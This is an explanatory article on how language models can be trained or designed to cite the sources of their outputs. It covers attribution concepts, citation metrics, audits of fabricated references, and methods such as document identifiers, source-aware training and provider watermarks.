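# Training and designing language models so that their outputs can be traced to sources

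## What it means to trace a model's output to a source

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. If a user asks one for the diameter of the Moon, it will probably answer "3,475 kilometres", which is correct. If the user then asks where the figure comes from, the model may name a NASA fact sheet, or a textbook that does not exist. Source attribution is the branch of research that studies how to make a system name a source document for what it has written, and how to check that source.

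If a model cites a fact sheet for the Moon's diameter, the citation could mean that a reader who opens the fact sheet will find the figure of 3,475 kilometres there, which makes it a supporting source. It could also mean that the model produced the figure because the fact sheet was in its training data, which makes it a causal source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the Moon question as its running example and calls the two kinds of attribution corroborative and contributive. Two research communities had been using the word "attribution" for these different things and had developed their methods and metrics separately.

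Worledge and colleagues fit both kinds into one scheme. Take a stretch of the model's output, z, and a candidate document s from some collection D. An evaluator v gives the pair a score, and the attributions are all the pairs whose score reaches a cutoff α:

A = {(z, s) : s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

The choice of v determines what kind of sources A lists and what D can contain. If v measures whether the text of s implies the answer, A lists supporting sources, and D can be any library, including books published after the model was finished. If v measures how the output would change without s, A lists causal sources, and D must be material that went into the model, which in practice means its training data.

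The two lists can differ a good deal. An astronomy textbook published last month supports the figure but cannot have caused the model's answer. Conversely, Worledge and colleagues note that methods for measuring influence sometimes flag training documents unrelated to the content of the answer. An answer that states a popular fact has many supporting sources but perhaps no single cause. The Moon's diameter, for example, appears on a great many web pages, and removing any one of them from the training data would probably change nothing.

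Which sources a person needs depends on the task. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a model wants supporting sources, to check the draft against local law, and may also want causal sources, to find out whose wording the draft borrows. A developer who finds a wrong answer gets little help from a source that supports the right answer, because it shows that the model made an error but not why.

### How ordinary training loses the source

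Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next word slightly better. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T, training lowers the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

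where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The exponential of L is the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At a perplexity of 10 the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and researchers who retrain a model to cite usually want to know whether its perplexity has gone up. What the model can state from its weights alone afterwards, with no document in front of it, is its parametric knowledge.

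Nothing in that loss refers to documents. Each training step takes a batch of passages from many places, calculates how to change the weights to predict all of them better, and applies the combined change to the same weights that earlier batches changed. Training keeps no record of which passage pushed the model towards "3,475". If the source's title and web address were not in the training text, the model could not learn them. The pretraining objective rewards only predicting the next word, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* that it does not model whether a statement is true either.

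Models can cite from memory because citations are text too. The title, authors and year of a famous paper appear in thousands of reference lists, so a model can learn to reproduce them. For an obscure paper, it may learn little more than the format of a reference, and will then fill in likely names. Because a model can learn a reference from other papers' bibliographies, even an accurate one does not show that the model learned anything from the cited paper itself.

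Developers can try to restore the link to the source in two later training stages. Continual pretraining is further next-word training of an existing model on new text, such as a company's files or a set of encyclopedia articles. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and answers so that it learns to respond to a question instead of just continuing the text. A developer can insert a document identifier (a title, code or other string that names one training document) into the text used for continual pretraining, then use instruction tuning to show the model that an answer should end with the right identifier. A citation that the model produces from its weights in this way is an internal citation, which some papers call intrinsic source citation.

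Other methods work on the model's reasoning. Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, though it does not always reflect how the model reached that answer. In rationale distillation, a strong teacher model writes such reasoning for many questions, and developers train a smaller student model to reproduce it. If the teacher's reasoning includes citations, the student learns to write them too.

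### The two usual alternatives

Most work on citation leaves the model's memory unchanged and searches for sources when a question comes in. A retrieval system places documents in the prompt, and the model writes its answer with external citations, meaning citations to those documents. Some systems answer first and then search for support. Search has large practical advantages because the evidence can be newer than the training data and the model doesn't need retraining. But systems that search also make citation errors. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation of four generative search engines in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the generated content. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with web access still fabricate references. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*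 (2026), every article that the tools named in the scored runs existed, but Google's NotebookLM altered seven quotations. Search also doesn't establish what caused the model to write a claim. A model that already has the Moon's diameter in its weights may take the figure from there and cite whichever retrieved page happens to contain it.

Tracing after the fact takes a finished model and one of its outputs, and scores each training document by how much it contributed to that output. The best-known example is influence functions, which estimate the contribution mathematically. This approach looks for causal sources directly and leaves the model unchanged, but it requires a lot of computing because the training data of a large model is vast. Worledge and colleagues describe a workaround that first filters the data by word overlap with the query, then computes influence only for the documents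 that remain. This saves a great deal of computing, but it excludes influential documents on other subjects before their influence is measured. The method also needs access to the training data, and it produces a list of scores for an analyst rather than the citation in the answer that a reader would want.

A model that is itself changed to cite sources could give a citation with its answer, without a search, to a document it was trained on. The citation alone would not show that the model drew the answer from that document.

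### How researchers score citations

Suppose a model answers a question about the Moon with four claims and three citations.

| Claim | Cited document | Does the document back the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon is 3,475 km across | A | Yes |
| It orbits the Earth in about 27 days | B | Yes |
| It formed about 4.5 billion years ago | C | No, C only describes craters |
| Its gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's | none | – |

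Citation precision is the share of citations that are right, and citation recall is the share of claims that are properly backed. If an answer has three citations, two of them right, and four claims, two of them properly backed, its precision is 0.67 and its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.57 in this example. Studies usually report both precision and recall because a model can raise its recall by citing as much as possible, and its precision by citing only when it is sure.

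Other studies compute the same two numbers against an answer key. If the key for this question lists documents A and D, the model has cited one of the two expected sources (recall 0.5), and only one of its three citations is on the list (precision 0.33). Document B counts as an error even though it supports its claim. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of the field, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2026) recommend using the key where a dataset comes with annotated evidence and checking support directly where it does not. Scores from the two methods are not comparable, even when papers give them the same name.

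The direct check is often automated with a natural language inference model, which takes a document and a claim and predicts whether the document entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the document must accept the claim. Schreieder and colleagues count 33 papers that compute citation precision this way. For example, a page that gives the Moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometres entails the claim that its diameter is 3,475 kilometres, though the checker has to calculate the diameter by doubling the radius. A page that says the Moon is about a quarter as wide as the Earth may look relevant, but it does not entail that claim. A claim that passes the check may still be false, since the document may be wrong. The check also can't show whether the document caused the output, because it compares only the two texts and doesn't examine the language model that produced the claim.

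Hits@k, the share of questions for which the right document is among the k highest-ranked, suits methods in which the model ranks identifiers. If the right document comes 1st, 3rd, 8th and 40th on four questions, Hits@1 is 25%, Hits@5 is 50% and Hits@10 is 75%. The size of the collection matters a lot, because random guessing gives a Hits@10 of 10% over a hundred documents but 0.01% over a hundred thousand.

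### How well unmodified models cite from memory

Language models' early record of citing sources was poor. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 160 questions about agriculture and requested evidence for its answers. Only 65 of the 450 references it gave (14%) existed. The invented ones looked plausible because they named leading journals and gave volume and issue numbers that matched the year. About 85% of the real ones were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess from the topic. An agricultural scientist then checked 50 existing references against ChatGPT's claims about them. Five supported the claim fully, six partly, and 39 not at all.

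Three audits from 2026 cover later models, and their results vary widely. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, they could not verify 14% to 95% of the references. Those rates pool runs with and without online search, which made no consistent difference. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten mostly small models in four fields and found that 11.4% of GPT-5-mini's references were fabricated, compared with 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Two models were in both audits. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 14% in the first and 29% in the second, while Llama 4 Maverick had 46% and 34%. Fabrication rates evidently depend on the subject and the prompt as well as the model, so a single rate for a model is of limited use.

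The errors fit the idea that models recall references that appeared many times in their training data. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the share of fabricated references rose with the stated publication year, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, and the titles that recurred across runs were famous ones, such as "U-Net" in computer vision. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier finding that accuracy grows with the logarithm of a paper's citation count.

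In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models supply references without search. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it, with an identifier such as a DOI. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and 14.9% had the correct title, identifier, journal, year and authors. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that could not be found and 31.8% were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 54.6% correct in every field, and GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, the rate was 21.3%.

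When a model identified a real paper, it got the journal right in 97% of cases but the author list in only 52%, typically keeping the true first author and inventing the rest. The study's design limits what these numbers mean, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference had itself been fabricated, so the models had no true original to recover. Topaz and colleagues counted any real paper with a working identifier as verifiable and did not check whether it supported the passage.

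The best evidence on the newest models comes from Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions drawn from court decisions and compared the statute sections they cited with those the court had relied on. In the condition where models worked from memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The worst open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) invented 53%. The best models almost never invented a section, but statutes make this easier because sections are numbered consecutively and a plausible guess will often be a real section.

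Citing a real section is much easier than citing the right one. Working from memory, the large providers' proprietary models matched the sections the court cited with an F1 of only 0.26 to 0.60, and no open-weight model scored above 0.33. With a search tool, the proprietary models scored between 0.46 and 0.66. The court may not have cited every section that bears on a case, so some of the shortfall may again come from an incomplete answer key.

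The same benchmark shows why an identifier has to name a version of a document if it is to lead a reader to the support. A section of a Thai statute keeps its number when Parliament rewrites it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections, either in the wording in force when the court ruled or in today's wording. On the 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, using today's wording lowered answer scores by 0.45 points out of ten, but lowered citation F1 by only 0.04. The models were citing the right section number but using the wrong version of its text.

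### How much work has gone into changing the model

Few papers have changed a model or its training data so that the model can supply sources from its weights, by the count of Schreieder and colleagues. They screened 805 publications and kept 134 on generating text with references to evidence. Of these, 126 used evidence from outside the model, most often by retrieving it before the answer, and 25 dealt with what they call parametric attribution, where the source comes from the weights. Some papers did both. Eighteen of the 25 only tested existing models, as Zuccon and colleagues did. Four were "data-centric", meaning that they altered or generated training data, and three were "model-centric", meaning that they changed the architecture or the training objective.

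Two of those three propose a method. One attaches identifiers to documents during pretraining, and the other trains a student model on a teacher model's cited reasoning. The second could just as easily count as data-centric, since it mostly changes the text the student learns from, so the line between the four and the three is not sharp.

The survey appeared in July 2026, but its search dates from February 2025, and it includes only five papers from that year. The search looked for "citation", "attribution" or "quote" in titles and abstracts. A second search with terms such as "provenance tracing" found only five more relevant papers, which suggests that the choice of search terms excluded few. However, both searches kept only work that generates text with explicit references to evidence. An architecture that stores sources in separate modules, or routes its predictions through named concepts,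 could easily fall outside that definition. Three is therefore a low estimate even for early 2025.

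## Attaching document identifiers to training text

To train a model to name its training documents, a developer can add their names to the training text, so that the model learns to predict sources along with the other words. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) classes this as "prior-based" sourcing, because the developer inserts a marker before training and later looks for it in the output. The resulting attribution is explicit and readers can check it, but the developer has to change the data or the training run.

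### Two precursors from 2022

Meta AI trained Galactica, a family of language models for science, on 106 billion tokens of text, mostly from research papers. Before training, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) rewrote the citations in those papers. They replaced citation numbers with the title of the cited work and its first author's surname, such as "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter", and enclosed each reference between an opening and a closing marker. Ordinary next-word training then taught the models which titles tend to follow which sentences. To get a citation, a user ends the prompt with the opening marker, and the model continues with a title.

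The largest Galactica model had 120 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). It named the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, and for 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields. Given the text before a citation in a paper outside the training data, it predicted the cited work 36.6% of the time. The smallest model, about a thousand times smaller, scored around 7% on all three tests. The best score from any of the three search systems that Taylor and colleagues tried was 30.9% on the first test, 17.3% on the second and 8.2% on the third.

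A title is only one possible identifier. Taylor and colleagues also trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model in two versions, one with titles and one with alphanumeric codes, and asked each for the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods. They sorted the results by how often the training data mentioned each paper:

| Mentions of the paper | Titles: right | Titles: invented | Codes: right | Codes: invented |
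|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 38.8% | 3.0% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 63.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

The remaining answers named the wrong paper. Because a title describes its paper, a model can sometimes work out the title of a paper it has barely seen, but it can also make up a title that doesn't exist. A code doesn't describe its paper, so the model can't work it out this way. The model with codes seldom invented one, but for rarely mentioned papers it nearly always gave another paper's code, and a reader would have to open that paper to notice the error. Taylor and colleagues chose titles for Galactica because titles were correct more often.

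In Galactica's training text, a work's identifier appears in the papers that cite it rather than in the work itself. Like any reference learned from bibliographies, Galactica's citations can help a reader find a source that supports a statement, but they don't show which training documents caused the model to generate it.

The other precursor attached identifiers to the documents themselves. In *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to replace the separate index that a conventional search engine keeps. They trained it to output a document's identifier when given the document's opening (indexing), and to output the identifier of a document that answers a given question (retrieval). The top result for a question q is the identifier j with the highest probability P(j | q).

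The documents were Wikipedia articles, about 228,000 in the largest collection. Tay and colleagues compared three kinds of identifier. The first was a new, unique token for each article, and the second was an arbitrary number that the model wrote out digit by digit. The third was based on content. They sorted the articles into ten clusters, split each large cluster into ten again, and joined the cluster numbers, so that articles on similar subjects had identifiers with the same opening digits. On the largest collection, an 11-billion-parameter model ranked the correct article first (Hits@1) for 40.4% of questions with content-based identifiers, 23.8% with arbitrary numbers and 24.0% with single tokens. A dual encoder of the same size, which turns questions and documents into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match, reached 24.3%.

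The direction of training mattered even more. In a test on the middle-sized collection, models trained to generate the identifier from the text had a Hits@1 of 13.5%, models trained only to generate the text from the identifier scored 0%, and models trained in both directions scored 13.2%. Training on text that follows its identifier is therefore not enough for a model to produce identifiers for questions. It also has to be trained to generate them.

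A differentiable search index returns a list of documents, and the reader must find the answer in them. It also doesn't learn the documents' contents in much detail. In their main experiments, Tay and colleagues trained on only the first 32 tokens of each article, and performance dropped substantially when they used more than 64.

### Source-aware training

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to answer a question and then name the training document that contained the answer, using only its weights. Neither of the systems above did both.

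Khalifa and colleagues built BioCite, a synthetic collection of 100,000 short documents about fictional people. It contains six kinds of fact: a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. Each document mixes facts about two to four people and has about four sentences on average. One of the longer documents has eight sentences about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin. Its identifier is bro-goo-aus-joh, which joins the first three letters of each surname in random order. Khalifa and colleagues wanted an identifier that had some connection with the text but that a model could not get directly from the question. A single surname does little to identify a document, because with only 557 surnames in use and about three people per document, each surname should appear in over 500 documents.

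Training starts from an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and has two stages. The first is continual pretraining on all 100,000 documents with their identifiers inserted. If x̂ᵢ is document i with its identifier and θ stands for the model's weights, training looks for the weights that

maximise Σᵢ log P(x̂ᵢ ; θ)

Training uses the ordinary next-word objective, and the model predicts the attached identifiers in the same way as the rest of the text. The only addition to the model is a pair of special tokens that mark where an identifier begins and ends.

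Developers also need to change how they feed documents to a model. They usually pack many short documents into one long training sequence to use their hardware fully. A model predicts each token using attention, a mechanism that draws on the tokens before it, which in a packed sequence include other people's biographies. When TinyLlama had to predict the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh, it could therefore have linked it to facts from other documents earlier in the sequence. Attention across documents badly damaged citation in early trials, so Khalifa and colleagues blocked it in all their experiments.

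The second stage is instruction tuning, on questions drawn from only half of the documents. Each example has a prompt zᵢ, a correct response rᵢ and the identifier cᵢ of the document that supports it, and training looks for the weights that

maximise Σᵢ [ log P(rᵢ | zᵢ ; θ) + log P(cᵢ | rᵢ, zᵢ ; θ) ]

In the example, z is an instruction to answer with evidence, followed by the question "Where does Lora Johnston work?" The response r is "Microsoft Teams", which BioCite treats as a company, and the identifier c is bro-goo-aus-joh. The left-hand term rewards the correct answer, and the right-hand term rewards the correct identifier given the question and answer. Neither term refers to how the model arrived at the answer, so the model predicts the identifier separately, after answering.

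The test uses 20,000 questions about the other half of the documents. The model was trained on these documents with their identifiers, but not on example questions whose answers cite them. This is the realistic case, because writing example questions for every document in a large training set would not be practical. After the model has written its answer, the testers add the marker that opens an identifier and let the model continue. They restrict the continuation to identifiers that occur in BioCite, so every wrong citation still names a real document.

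### Where to put the identifier

Khalifa and colleagues compared four versions of the training text:

| Placement | What the model reads | Citing documents it did not practise on |
|---|---|---|
| None | All the sentences | Nothing to cite |
| Start | Identifier, then all the sentences | Poor |
| End | All the sentences, then identifier | Poor |
| After every sentence | Sentence, identifier, sentence, identifier, and so on | Hits@1 of 47.3% |

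Putting the identifier at the end of a document fails, even though a citation normally follows the text it supports, because the model learns to associate the identifier with the whole document and not with each fact in it. During pretraining, the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh always came after all eight sentences about four people. At test time, it has to come after a single fact about Lora Johnston. Instruction tuning trains the model to predict the identifier from a single fact for half of the documents, but this ability did not carry over to the rest.

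The search index of Tay and colleagues learned the same mapping, from a document to its identifier, and in that case the mapping did carry over to questions. One version that had never trained on questions ranked the right article first for 25.1% of them in the largest collection. This is likely because it trained only on the opening of each article, which usually names the article's subject, and the questions often name that subject too. A BioCite question, by contrast, may be about any of several unrelated facts in a document.

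When the identifier comes at the start, the model learns to produce each fact after an identifier. A user's question contains no identifier, and this placement gave poor citations and much worse answers than the other placements. The result fits the 0% that Tay and colleagues got when they trained only from identifier to text.

Repeating the identifier after every sentence lets the model practise identifying the source from a small amount of text, but it also added about 80% to the number of training tokens. BioCite's sentences are only around 14 tokens long, so an identifier of the same length would add proportionally less to ordinary prose. Repetition also weakened the model's general ability to predict text, which Khalifa and colleagues measured as perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose in every version, including the one without identifiers, because BioCite's template sentences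 are unlike real writing. It rose most when the identifier followed every sentence, since strings like bro-goo-aus-joh are even less like real writing.

### Reciting the document before naming it

A single identifier at the end of a document can work if the model, after answering, recites the rest of the document from memory, starting just after the fact it used, and then gives the identifier. For Lora Johnston, it would write "Microsoft Teams", then the two sentences about Kyle Goodwin that follow in the document, then bro-goo-aus-joh. The instruction-tuning examples have the same form.

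Recitation helps because it recreates the conditions of pretraining, where the identifier came right after the document's closing sentences. The model has those sentences in its context when it generates the identifier, rather than only an isolated fact. Khalifa and colleagues call this chain-of-thought attribution, although the intermediate text is recitation and contains no reasoning about which source is right.

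The method gave reasonable citations for documents outside the tuning half. Its perplexity was substantially lower than with an identifier after every sentence, though still higher than with no identifiers. No other version did better on both citation and perplexity. However, the method makes the tuning examples longer, and the model has to write the extra text every time it answers. That text is a few short sentences in BioCite, but a fact on page two of a twenty-page report would have eighteen pages after it, so a practical version would need to recite a short passage instead. A mistake in the recitation could also lead the model to the wrong identifier.

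### What the model learned

With an identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for the model trained without identifiers. So learning to cite did not crowd out the facts. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the training ties the model more closely to its training data, which helps it to answer. Better citation can't be the whole explanation, however, because the version that answered best was worse at citing. That version used random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, and it compares with the surname version as follows:

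| Identifier | Correct answers | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surname prefixes | 88.8% | 47.3% |
| Random digits | 95.9% | 39.8% |

Khalifa and colleagues calculated Hits@1 only over questions that the model answered correctly. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all questions that received both a correct answer and a correct citation. This share is about 42% for surname prefixes and 38% for random digits, a smaller lead for surnames than on Hits@1 alone. Choosing one of the 100,000 documents at random would be correct 0.001% of the time, so both versions had learned a great deal about which fact belongs to which document.

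A model could still choose identifiers by matching letters in a person's surname. If the question names Lora Johnston and the identifier contains "joh", the model could look for identifiers with those three letters and ignore the fact in the question. To check, Khalifa and colleagues took the model's ten most likely identifiers for each question and compared the lists for every pair of questions about people with the same surname. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. A model that used only the surname would give nearly identical lists, with an index close to 1. The average over 352,000 pairs was 0.08, or roughly one or two shared identifiers out of ten.

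This rules out guessing from the surname, but it doesn't show that the model used the particular fact. A model that had only linked each full name to some documents would also give different lists for Adelyn West and Alissa West. The random identifiers are better evidence against guessing, because an eight-digit number contains no letters of anyone's name, and the model still ranked the correct one first for 39.8% of its correct answers.

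### Why the sentences need shuffling

All of these results depend on shuffling the documents' sentences before pretraining. Khalifa and colleagues made three versions of each document with the sentences in different orders, which increased the training text from 5.7 million to 17.1 million tokens. As an alternative, they tried copying each fact into several other documents. Shuffling improved both the model's answers and Hits@1, while copying improved only the answers.

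The shuffling probably matters because only a document's opening sentence forces the model to learn a link between a single fact and the source. The model has to produce the identifier from that sentence alone, but after every later sentence it can copy the identifier from a few words back, since attention reaches everything earlier in the document. Each new order gives another sentence a chance to come first. In three random orders of a four-sentence document, any given sentence comes first at least once about 58% of the time.

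This would also help explain why the model found documents with more facts harder to cite, since each of their sentences comes first less often. Khalifa and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the identifier of a longer document having to carry more knowledge. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right. A developer could test this by training on each sentence separately with its document's identifier. If copying is the problem, this would fix it with less compute than more shuffling.

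The failure to improve results by copying facts into several documents is harder to interpret, because each copied fact has several correct sources. If the scoring accepted only one of them, Hits@1 could stay flat even if the model had learned more.

### One source for every fact

BioCite states each fact in exactly one document. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave facts with several sources to later work. Lora Johnston doesn't exist outside BioCite, and the test questions concern documents not used in instruction tuning, so the model can only have learned where she works from her document, bro-goo-aus-joh. That document is therefore both the supporting source and the causal source, so a single score covers both, which would not be true for real text.

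When the surname version answered correctly, it cited the wrong document more than half the time. In those cases, the model had learned the fact from one document but cited another that didn't contain it. Even with a collection built to make citation simple, the model often learned a fact without learning to cite its source.

In ordinary training data, the two kinds of source differ. If a developer attached an identifier to every page that gives the Moon's diameter, thousands of identifiers would be correct, and the model might output the most frequent one or the one that is easiest to generate.

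The experiment is also far from normal pretraining in other ways. The model made ten passes over three versions of the data, so it processed each document about thirty times. Every fact followed one of six templates, and the questions used nearly the same words as the documents. Real documents word the same fact in different ways, and many facts have to be pieced together from several sentences. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such documents and found that identifiers at the end rarely worked for reworded facts, and that placing identifiers closer to each fact helped only slightly.

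Khalifa and colleagues list three limitations of their work: its small scale, its synthetic data and the computation needed to train on the extra text. To reduce that computation, they suggest attaching identifiers only to sources that a developer would want a model to cite, such as Wikipedia. The model could then cite only those sources, even for something it had learned elsewhere.

### Watermarks that name a data provider

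Citing one document out of 100,000 is hard, and some uses don't require it. A publisher that licenses its archive to an AI company may only want to know when a model's output draws on that archive. In *WASA*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to identify the data provider behind a text with a watermark that readers can't see. In their experiments, a provider is either a single book or a whole field of research on the preprint server arXiv. They exclude individual documents as too small to have a recognisable character.

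Lu and colleagues give each provider a watermark of ten characters, chosen from six Unicode characters that are invisible on most platforms. This allows 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different watermarks. They insert the watermark only into the sentences most typical of the provider, which are the top 20% by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. They place it at a random point in each sentence so that the model learns to produce it after text of varying length.

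They then continue the pretraining of an existing model on this text, with two changes. A special token before each watermark tells the model to switch from words to watermark characters. The model also has separate output layers for the two. An ordinary model chooses each token from its entire vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries. After the special token, this one chooses among the six watermark characters only, and once it has written ten of them it goes back to words. Training maximises the sum of two log-likelihoods:

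L = Σ log P_word(uⱼ | everything before uⱼ) + Σ log P_mark(wⱼ | everything before wⱼ)

Here the u's are the word tokens and the w's are the ten characters of the watermark. The separation makes the watermark easier to learn and lets the model's operator obtain one at any point. If the model finishes a passage without a watermark, the operator adds the special token to the end, which forces the model to generate one.

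To test the method, Lu and colleagues took 50 of the selected sentences from each provider, removed the watermarks and had the model continue them. They counted a watermark as correct if it belonged to the provider of the opening sentence. For comparison, they ran two methods that judge the finished text from outside: BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and a machine-learning method that compares meanings. These are the results for arXiv:

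| Providers | Random guess | BM25 | Comparison of meanings | WASA, GPT-2 Large | WASA, Llama 2 7B | WASA, Llama 2 7B, right provider in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 54.7% | 52.8% | 74.8% | 77.4% | 99.4% |
| 25 | 4% | 46.1% | 42.8% | 66.5% | 72.4% | 96.6% |
| 50 | 2% | 26.9% | 36.9% | 56.4% | 63.2% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 19.9% | 25.4% | 45.1% | 49.9% | 82.3% |

With ten providers, the two outside methods did somewhat better on text from Llama 2, at about 60% each. The model's accuracy falls by about a third as the number of providers grows from ten to a hundred, but the other methods' accuracy falls faster. When the model was wrong, it nearly always gave another provider's watermark. Lu and colleagues recommend producing a shortlist when there are many providers. A publisher could use a shortlist of five to decide whether a passage is worth a closer look, but the list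 would be a poor basis for dividing royalties.

The opening sentences come from the training data, which makes the test easier. The test also measures resemblance, because Lu and colleagues define the source of a text as the provider whose data correlates with it most. They use the provider of the opening sentence as a stand-in for that source. A model that continues a sentence about black holes in the style of an astrophysics paper should produce the astrophysics watermark, even if it learned the words and facts in its continuation from Wikipedia during its original pretraining. The study sets aside cases where the text draws more on the original pretraining data than on any provider's data.

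*DebugLM* (2026), a newer system in the same line, trains a model to write a tag that names the training dataset behind each answer. With Llama 3 8B, the tags were right 95.9% of the time on average across five datasets, one of which, ChatDoctor, consists of medical conversations. The researchers also trained the same model without tags and used outside methods to sort its answers by dataset. A method based on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B reached 98.0%, and simple word overlap reached 94.4%. When the datasets are this different, an outside classifier can identify the source from the text alone as well as the tags do, without any change to the model that writes the answers. *DebugLM*'s practical advantage is that the tag comes with the answer and needs no second system.

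The watermarks did little damage to the model's writing. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 12.66 after training on watermarked text and 12.47 after training on the same text without watermarks. Its naturalness score fell more, from 7.7 to 6.9, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the invisible characters themselves caused the drop.

Anyone who wants to hide a source can delete the watermark characters with a simple script, but the operator can feed the cleaned text back into the model to regenerate the watermark. In a test with ten arXiv providers and GPT-2 Large, the regenerated watermarks identified the right provider 71.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the originals. Lu and colleagues also tried editing the text after removing the watermark. Accuracy was 65.1% when they inserted extra words amounting to 20% of the text, 70.0% when they deleted 20% of the words, and 69.2% when they replaced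 20% with synonyms. They did not establish whether the method would survive more sophisticated attacks.

Recovery works because the model uses only the content and style of the finished text, with no record of how it was produced. An operator could therefore feed in a paragraph written by a person, add the special token, and get a provider's watermark for that text too.

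## Teaching models to cite real documents from memory

Source-aware training worked on short, uniform biographies. Huang and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tried to get the same ability from models trained on encyclopedia articles, web pages and scientific papers. Given a question, and without any search, the model has to produce

R = ⟨(s₁, C₁), … , (sₘ, Cₘ)⟩

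where each s is a factual statement and each C is the set of titles of training documents that entail it.

Huang and colleagues chose titles as identifiers after a preliminary test on scientific papers. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter Llama model on papers, each followed by its identifier, then gave it each paper and had it rank the identifiers. The model ranked the right title first for 53.3% of papers, compared with 32.0% for the best kind of keyword string and 2.0% for numbers built from nested clusters, the kind of identifier that did best in the search index of Tay and colleagues. Titles had an advantage from the start, because the model could already pick the right one for 9.7% of papers before this training.

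### Where appended titles fail

The baseline method, which Huang and colleagues call Passive Indexing, cuts each document into stretches of 768 tokens, adds the title to the end of each stretch and continues pretraining on the result. To see how far the link between text and title extends, they used RepliQA, a collection of 7,182 fictional documents that were new to the model. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model progressively less of a document and recorded how often it ranked the right title first (Hits@1):

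| What the model has in front of it | Title at the end | Title at the end, more passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| A question and its reference answer | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% |

The table shows that Hits@1 falls from 27.0% to 5.8% when the model is given an excerpt in the document's own words instead of the whole document, so the link to the title often fails even without rewording. Huang and colleagues instead blame paraphrase. Many questions restate a fact or combine several, so the answer isn't a quotation from the document and the model doesn't associate it with the title. Extra passes over the data make the model much better at naming whole documents, slightly better with excerpts, and worse with questions. This matches what Khalifa and colleagues found on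 their biographies, where the model associated an identifier at the end with the whole document.

Placing the title after every fact instead of at the end barely raised citation precision on RepliQA, from 2.4% to 2.5%, although the same placement had reached a Hits@1 of 47.3% on the biographies. Huang and colleagues point to the rigid structure of the biographies, in which each sentence was a self-contained fact. Copying the title from earlier in the passage may also play a part, and was probably a weakness of the training on biographies too.

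Questions that draw on several documents are harder still, because ordinary training text seldom places two titles next to the facts that each one supports. More training on a subject doesn't seem to be enough. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), no model scored above 7 out of 100 at recalling the authorities that court opinions rely on. Additional pretraining on legal text helped a model detect wrong citations but not supply the right ones.

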